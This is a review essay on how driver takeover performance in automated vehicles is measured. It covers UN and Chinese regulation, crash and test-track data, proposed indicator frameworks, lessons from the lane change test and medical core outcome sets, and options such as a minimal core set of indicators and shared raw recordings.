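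The European Union's own regulation covers fully automated vehicles. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can hand control back to a driver. The United States helped draft the global technical regulation, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles rather than seek approval before sale. The global regulation would bind them only if the federal regulator made it a national standard.

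China is preparing a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 and strengthen user training. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), on the state-run portal China.org.cn, reports that drafting was complete in June 2026 and the standard was awaiting approval. The standard will include standardised test scenarios, which could make takeovers in different cars easier to compare if they include a human driver and record what that driver does.

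#### Level 3 cars

Very few Level 3 cars have reached buyers. Honda leased a small series in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with a system for its 7 Series in 2024. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes Great Britain's official list of vehicles that count as self-driving. With so few Level 3 cars in use, most records of takeovers on real roads come from Level 2 systems.

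### Takeovers in real cars

Simulator indicators can be hard to apply to real crashes. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with a Level 2 system that entered a motorway exit in China in October 2022 at 111 km/h without slowing. The system stopped steering 2.4 seconds before the crash and switched off completely 1.75 seconds before it, with no warning. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. There was no takeover request, so takeover time in the usual sense is undefined. The driver responded 1.65 seconds after the system stopped steering and 1.0 second after it switched off completely.

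Li and colleagues then staged similar situations on a closed track with two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers. The cars drove into bends at 60 to 120 km/h and towards stationary objects at 60 or 100 km/h, three times in each scenario. Two young, experienced drivers supervised.

Neither car issued a takeover request in any test, so Li and colleagues treated other warnings as requests. In the bends, the lane-departure warning came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both cars switched off lane keeping when they gave the warning. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 16 metres in 0.47 seconds. Even the shortest average takeover time in Zhang's collection is longer than either of these warning times.

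The warnings for stationary objects came earlier, between 1.67 and 8.12 seconds before a collision. When the drivers had to step in after a warning, they took between 0.48 and 1.83 seconds. They were alert and expected trouble, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading would react. In nine cases the car did not recognise the object at all. Neither car detected an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box.

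Li and colleagues use these tests to derive minimum times for a safe takeover of 4.12 seconds when the driver must brake and 1.87 seconds when the driver must steer. The braking time is the sum of the average takeover time found by Zhang and colleagues, 2.72 seconds, and the average time left before impact when the test drivers intervened in the nine unrecognised cases, 1.40 seconds. But an average is a poor minimum, because many drivers take longer. The 1.40 seconds also partly reflects the test instructions, which told drivers to wait until TTC had fallen to 2 seconds.

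The figure for steering is weaker still. It is the same 1.40 seconds plus the 0.47 seconds of warning that one of the cars gave. By this method, if a car warned only 0.2 seconds ahead, the time required for a safe takeover would be 1.60 seconds, so a later warning lowers the requirement. The drivers did not take over in the bends either, because the closed track made it safe to let the cars drift out of their lanes. The tests are good evidence that these two cars warned too late, but not of how much time a driver needs.

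The new UN rules may lead to better road data. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, published by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, notes that the rules provide for monitoring cars in use and for an on-board data storage system. If the stored data include the times of each takeover request and of the automation switching off, researchers could calculate the interval between them for ordinary drivers on ordinary roads. To judge takeover quality, they would also need data on the steering, braking and lane position that followed, and on the positions of surrounding vehicles.

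## The argument for a standard performance framework

Existing documents define many terms and measures for takeovers, but two laboratories can follow all of these documents and still publish results that can't be compared. Researchers have therefore called for a standard, but the word can refer to four different things, and an argument for one may not support another.

| Kind of standard | What it would fix for takeover time | Closest existing example |
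|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The term always refers to the interval up to the first deliberate input | ISO's named intervals |
| Calculation rules | A deliberate input is 2° of steering or 10% of brake travel | J2944 from SAE International, which often offers several options |
| Minimum set of indicators | Every study reports takeover time, whatever else it reports | None for takeovers in general |
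| Test with pass marks | Every system faces the same scene and fails if too many drivers respond too late | PADA-AD, which has fixed scenes but no pass marks |

Agreeing on one of these does not settle the others. Two laboratories could calculate every indicator identically but report different ones. If they agreed on a minimum set but not on how to calculate it, they would report the same indicators with values that could not be compared.

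### What researchers have proposed

Cao and colleagues propose a framework that divides the takeover into three stages. During orientation, drivers notice the request and react almost automatically, for example by looking up. Initiation begins once they have enough information to choose an action, and execution lasts from the start of the manoeuvre to its end. Each time measure belongs to one stage. The measures of takeover quality fall into five groups, which differ greatly in how often the 71 papers in their review used them:

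| Group | Examples | Uses in 71 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Mean speed, peak acceleration, jerk | 52 |
| Time or distance margin | Minimum TTC, time to lane crossing, collisions | 37 |
| Steering | Variability of the steering angle, reversals | 34 |
| Offset in the lane | SDLP, largest offset | 28 |
| Braking | Peak pedal input, number of braking actions | 5 |

The framework makes gaps easy to see. Only three of the 71 papers timed the end of the manoeuvre, so most studies have no time measure for the execution stage. Some of the sorting is doubtful, though. Cao and colleagues place hands-on time in the initiation stage, after the driver has decided what to do, but Liang and colleagues suggest that getting physically ready is closer to a reflex. The framework also covers only objective measures, so it leaves out workload and comfort. Above all, it sorts indicators without choosing between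 them. Cao and colleagues leave the standard documentation to further research.

Liang and colleagues collected their 38 indicators from four earlier reviews and other papers. In the 2025 preprint of their review, they object to dividing indicators into time and quality because some belong to both. TTC, for example, is a length of time, but researchers read it as a sign of safety. Liang and colleagues instead divide indicators into those about the vehicle and those about the driver. The vehicle indicators describe movement along the road, across it, or both. Collisions belong to the last group because a driver can avoid a crash by braking or steering. The driver indicators fall into four groups by the kind of data: cognition tests, rating scales, bodily signals and behaviour, which includes takeover time.

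The preprint presents this scheme as an aid to building standard frameworks and to choosing indicators for a particular context. Those aims can conflict, because a standard calls for everyone to use the same indicators. The scheme can help with both only because it catalogues indicators without requiring anyone to use them.

The version published in June 2026 goes further towards standardisation. Liang and colleagues recommend validated questionnaires and call for a combined score that covers driving and experience. But they would let researchers set the weights according to their design goals or participants' preferences, so two teams could calculate different scores from the same takeovers. They also favour flexible time budgets over fixed ones, but engineers who vary the time budget still need fixed measures to find out whether varying it helps.

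### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind these proposals has four premises:

1. Researchers need to compare and pool takeover results.
2. They cannot do this while studies use different indicators.
3. A common set of indicators can mean the same thing across situations.
4. The gain from agreeing on such a set exceeds the cost.

#### Who needs comparable results?

Pooling results matters because takeover experiments are small. It takes about 435 drivers per group to tell a crash rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent. Twenty-two experiments with 20 drivers per group could together supply that many, if the researchers staged similar dangers and counted crashes in the same way.

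Engineers who set time budgets need comparable figures in seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds, starting at the first conscious input. If an engineer adds this to the 3.1 seconds that Peng's drivers took to press the button for manual mode, the time budget comes to 9.1 seconds. Adding it to the time those drivers took to make their first real input gives 13 seconds. That gap is an extreme case, but mixing end points always makes the budget wrong by the difference between them.

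Courts may need agreed definitions too. Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes after crashes to depend heavily on the car's event recorder, and call a standard interpretation of its logs crucial. If a car crashes after the driver has pressed the button but before the first steering input, whether the driver had taken over depends on which of those two actions defines a takeover.

Many experiments don't need a standard measure. A carmaker comparing two warning tones in one simulator can use any valid indicator, as long as it uses the same one for both. Researchers also need freedom to try new measures in order to find better ones. These are good reasons not to limit researchers to a fixed list, but with a required minimum set they could still add any measures they like.

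#### Do scenes matter more than indicators?

Calculating a measure differently can change results by as much as the effects that researchers study, and Liang and colleagues warn that inconsistent measures can even lead to opposite conclusions. The experiments also differ in much more than their indicators. The same review identifies 23 factors that influence takeover time, many of them interrelated, and notes that studies of the same factor use different settings and can get different results. Du et al. (2024) add that some experiments used only one scene, which cannot represent the range of takeovers on real roads. Simulators differ as well, and Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed whether different approaches to simulation lead to different outcomes in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*.

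Standardizing how takeover time is calculated would remove little of the variation between studies if most of it comes from differences in scenes, drivers and simulators. Suppose those differences alone would give the studies' average takeover times a standard deviation of 1 second, and differences in calculation alone would give them one of 0.5 seconds. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 seconds. Identical calculation rules would lower it to 1 second, a reduction of only 11 percent. If calculation contributed 1 second too, the reduction would be 29 percent.

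Studies that used shared indicators would still get different results, but the differences would reflect conditions researchers want to study, such as traffic or a bend in the road, rather than measurement choices such as a 10-degree steering threshold. Shared indicators are therefore necessary for comparing these studies, though far from sufficient.

#### Can one number mean the same thing everywhere?

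This is the weakest premise. TTC is undefined on an empty bend, and light braking can be appropriate in one situation and dangerous in another. In the experiment by Du et al., highway drivers had a far lower peak acceleration on bends than in lane changes, even though both figures were calculated by the same rule. If one carmaker published a figure for bends and a competitor published one for lane changes, readers could learn nothing about the cars from the difference. A standard could even make readers more likely to compare such figures by mistake, because they would see that both follow the same rule and have less reason to check what the drivers had to do.

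Requiring a safety margin in seconds while letting the indicator vary would not solve this, because the same margin can mean different levels of danger on different indicators. Cao and colleagues note that some researchers used time to lane crossing instead of time to collision (TTC) where no collision was imminent. Both are measured in seconds, but a car drifting gently in its lane can be 1.5 seconds from the line during ordinary driving, while a TTC of 1.5 seconds is one of ISO's thresholds for a near miss.

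A few measures mean the same thing in every scene, including whether the driver crashed and whether the driver responded to the takeover request at all. Expert ratings such as the TOC rating also apply to every scene, though they take trained raters hours to produce. Many more indicators become comparable within one type of situation, such as a blocked lane with a free lane beside it.

#### What does a standard cost?

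A standard framework takes time to write. SAE International's J2944 took eight years and runs to 171 pages, yet it does not specify any takeover scenario. Once the rules exist, following them takes little work, because a laboratory needs to program each calculation only once.

The larger drawbacks of a standard come from how people respond to it. If a test has pass marks, designers will work towards them. Suppose 100 drivers take a test that requires a minimum TTC of 1 second. A louder tone raises ten drivers' TTC from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, and an earlier icon raises ten others' from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The tone adds ten percentage points to the pass rate and the icon adds nothing, although the icon helped the drivers who were closest to crashing. Publishing the whole distribution instead of the pass rate would remove this incentive.

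A standard can also keep a weak measure in use. A committee that simply adopted the most common indicators in the count by Cao and colleagues would have chosen the time until the automation is off, SDLP and minimum TTC, although SDLP is a poor measure of any takeover that requires a lane change. Fixed scenes can also become outdated. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to resume control, so a test built around the 7 seconds common in experiments would not represent its system.

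### What happened to earlier standards

Whether the benefits of a standard framework outweigh its drawbacks is partly an empirical question, because other fields have already tried to standardise their measures. Research on driver distraction has a standard test, and clinical medicine has standard lists of outcomes.

#### The lane change test

The lane change test estimates how much a task such as operating a navigation system distracts a driver. In the procedure described in *Learning effects in the lane change task (LCT)* (Petzoldt, Baer and colleagues, 2011), participants do the task while driving a simulated car at a constant 60 km/h on an empty three-lane road. Signs about every 150 metres show which lane to move into, so participants change lanes roughly every 9 seconds. The main score is the mean deviation, the average distance between the driver's path and a reference path.

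Different faults can produce the same score. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a driver who starts each lane change 1 second (16.7 metres) late adds 16.7 × 3.5 / 150, or about 0.39 metres, to the mean deviation. A driver who changes lanes exactly on time but stays 0.39 metres off the reference path throughout gets the same score. Rognin, Alidra and colleagues tested the method with 17 participants and reported limitations.

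ISO (2010) made the lane change test an international standard. A calibration exercise across several laboratories supported it, including the British one that Lansdown describes in *The lane change test*. Standardizing the procedure did not guarantee comparable results, however, because participants improve with practice (Petzoldt, Brueggemann and Krems, 2014). A takeover test would have the same problem, since drivers take back control about a second faster the second time.

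Petzoldt and Krems (2014) compared the standard version of the test with versions in which participants could not predict where they would have to respond or, in one version, what they would have to do. Performance was worse overall in the less predictable versions, but by a similar amount for every distracting task. The standard test, though artificial, therefore ranked the tasks much as a more demanding one would, although an experiment can miss small differences between tasks. Because the absolute scores changed, a navigation system could meet a fixed pass mark in the predictable version and fail it in an unpredictable one, even if its rank among other systems stayed the same.

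ISO confirmed the standard in July 2022, 12 years after publishing it. A procedure adopted by a standards body can therefore remain in place for years despite published criticism, although the confirmation does not show how many laboratories use it. Keeping the procedure may be reasonable if it still ranks tasks correctly, but a poor takeover standard could be hard to correct later.

Takeover researchers could borrow the idea of calibration tasks from ISO's work on distraction. A laboratory can run these tasks to check whether its set-up is standardised and valid for measuring the demand on drivers' attention (ISO, 2019). A takeover equivalent would be one simple reference scene that every laboratory stages alongside its own experiment. If drivers took a median of 2.0 seconds in one laboratory's reference scene and 2.6 seconds in another's, readers would know to expect a difference of about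 0.6 seconds between the laboratories' other results, and would not credit that difference to a warning design.

#### Core outcome sets in medicine

A core outcome set is a list of outcomes that all clinical trials in a given area of health should measure and report as a minimum, though trials may measure others as well. A minimum set of takeover indicators would be very similar, and researchers have counted how often trials comply with core outcome sets.

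*A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely* (Hughes, Clarke and Williamson, 2021) looked for counts of uptake for 337 published sets and found them for only 17. The share of trials that measured a complete set ranged from none for gout to 82 percent for rheumatoid arthritis. Eleven sets had at least one count of complete use, and for eight of these, at least one count was 20 percent or lower. Uptake of most of the 337 sets may be lower than these figures suggest if researchers tend to check well-known sets.

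Keeping the list of outcomes short was not enough to ensure that trials measured them. The smallest set, for a bladder treatment after spinal cord injury, had one outcome, and 3 percent of trials measured it. The successful set for rheumatoid arthritis had seven outcomes, plus an eighth for trials lasting a year or more. But no trial measured all 19 outcomes in a set for chronic pain, so a very long list does not look promising either.

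Researchers also complied selectively. Among trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99 percent measured pain, but only 7 percent measured how patients got on with other people, although both were in the set. Painkiller trials would measure pain even without a standard. Similarly, takeover researchers would report takeover time anyway, so the test of a minimum set would be whether they also reported what they now tend to leave out, such as the number of drivers who never responded or the risk to the vehicle behind.

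Endorsement by regulators may explain why rheumatoid arthritis was different. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, dates the rheumatoid arthritis set to 1994. According to *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation*, the American drug regulator endorsed it in 1996 and the European one in 1998, and use then rose to almost 70 percent of trials in one study and 81 percent in an update. Other things also changed in those years, so the endorsements may not have caused the rise. Use of the psoriatic arthritis set rose too, from 4 of 17 trials in one study to 13 of 22 in a later one. Hughes and colleagues, who report these figures, do not link them to a regulator.

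Lack of awareness is one barrier to using these sets. In one study in that review, most trial leaders who had not measured the full set said they had not known about it when they designed the trial. In *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators* (Hughes, Williamson and Young, 2022), 13 British trial leaders likewise described awareness and understanding as helpful. Four other studies in the review mentioned a second barrier, a lack of validated measures or of agreement on which instrument to use. A set that requires trials to measure pain does not determine which questionnaire to use, just as a set that required TTC would not determine when a car is clear of the obstacle. Calculation rules therefore have to come before a minimum set, or at least with it.

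Even a successful core outcome set takes years to show results because, as *The COMET Handbook* points out, researchers must first design a trial, get it funded, run it and report it. Takeover experiments are shorter, so the delay should be shorter too. The medical sets are also specific to a disease, which *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* gives as the reason their outcomes are relevant. For example, gout trials are not expected to report the same outcomes as eczema trials. The precedent therefore favours separate lists for blocked lanes, bends and planned exits over a single list for every takeover.

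### Cheaper ways to comparable results

Researchers could get much of the benefit of a standard from three less demanding measures, which they can also combine.

#### A common core with additions

A small core would contain only results that keep their meaning in every scene. On the evidence about individual indicators, it could consist of:

- the time until the automation is off and the time until the first deliberate input, each with its median and 90th percentile
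- the number of drivers who never responded
- the number who crashed into anything or left the road
- the number who chose each manoeuvre, including stopping in a live lane

Studies would then add measures to suit the situation. A study with a blocked lane would report the minimum TTC to the obstacle and to the vehicle behind, and a study with a bend would report the largest lane offset. The core for voluntary takeovers would omit the two times because there is no takeover request to measure them from.

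The core's weakness is that crashes and missing responses are rare. In a typical experiment most of these counts would be zero, leaving little besides the two times. The core would be useful mainly for combining results from many experiments. Within one experiment, the situation-specific additions would provide most of the information, and somebody would have to decide which additions belong to which situation. The two groups that Du et al. used, lane changes and lane keeping, are a starting point, but they leave out planned exits. Each study would also need to name its additions in advance.

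#### Compulsory definitions

Journals could require every paper to state, in two or three sentences, each indicator's start and end points, thresholds and measurement window, and how it treats drivers who crashed or never responded. For example, a paper might state that takeover time runs from the start of the tone to a change of 2 degrees in the steering angle or 10 percent of brake travel, whichever comes first, and that two drivers who never responded count as slower than everyone else.

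Disclosing the end point takes almost no effort and leaves researchers free to use any measure. It would also let a meta-analysis include the end point among the factors that explain differences between studies. But it would not make the results comparable, because a reader who learns that one study used a 10-degree threshold still cannot calculate what its drivers would have scored with 2 degrees.

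#### Shared recordings

Raw recordings solve that problem, because anyone who has them can recalculate any indicator, as Happee and colleagues did with two earlier experiments. Recordings also preserve the full course of the takeover. Du and colleagues note that neither minimum TTC, which describes one moment, nor SDLP, which describes an overall level, captures the takeover as a continuous process.

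The files can be small. The experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* recorded vehicle positions, whether the automation was on, acceleration and deceleration, the steering angle, both pedals and the time. Recording ten such channels 60 times per second for one minute produces 36,000 numbers per takeover. At that rate, the 466 takeovers analysed in the experiment would produce about 17 million numbers, or roughly 67 megabytes at four bytes each.

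Sharing recordings has other drawbacks. Someone has to document the files, and Liang's thesis gives an idea of the work involved, with a chapter on the simulator experiment and its data set that covers the equipment, procedure and limitations. Video of drivers' faces also raises privacy concerns that steering angles hardly do. Finally, other researchers cannot calculate the following vehicle's TTC without the positions of surrounding vehicles, or clearance without the obstacle's dimensions. A standard for sharing would therefore need its own minimum list of channels, rather than indicators.

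Shared recordings are also the best protection against a standard that locks in a weak measure. If researchers in 2035 decide that today's definition of a near miss was wrong, they can recalculate old results from the recordings, which they could not do from published averages alone. Analysts could also use the recordings to pick whichever definition gives the result they want, so recordings work best when researchers also choose an indicator before the experiment.

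### Which kind of standard the argument supports

The case for a shared vocabulary needs only the first two premises, and both hold well enough. ISO has already defined most of the terms. The remaining step is to give separate names to the moment when the automation switches off and the driver's first deliberate input, as Cao and colleagues do, instead of calling both "takeover time".

The case for standard calculation rules is nearly as strong, because they remove differences between studies that are of no research interest. A brake threshold that suits emergencies misses gentle responses, so the evidence does not favour a single threshold for every scene. A rule can specify one threshold for urgent takeovers and another for the rest, as long as papers cite the version of the rule they used.

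The argument supports a minimum set of indicators only if it is a small core with additions for each type of situation. A single full list would make sense only if indicators kept their meaning across situations, and most do not. Experience in medicine also suggests that publishing a core set is not enough, and that a regulator or a group of journals would have to ask for it.

The argument does not yet support a test with pass marks. Fixed scenes are useful for ranking two displays in one laboratory, where even an artificial test may put them in the right order. A pass mark also requires the absolute score to be right, and researchers cannot yet convert a time to collision or a deceleration into a crash risk. An authority could avoid that problem by limiting the share of drivers who crash in the test. But to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of drivers would crash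 in one staged scene, a manufacturer would need 299 drivers in a row to take over without crashing, and the result would apply only to that scene.
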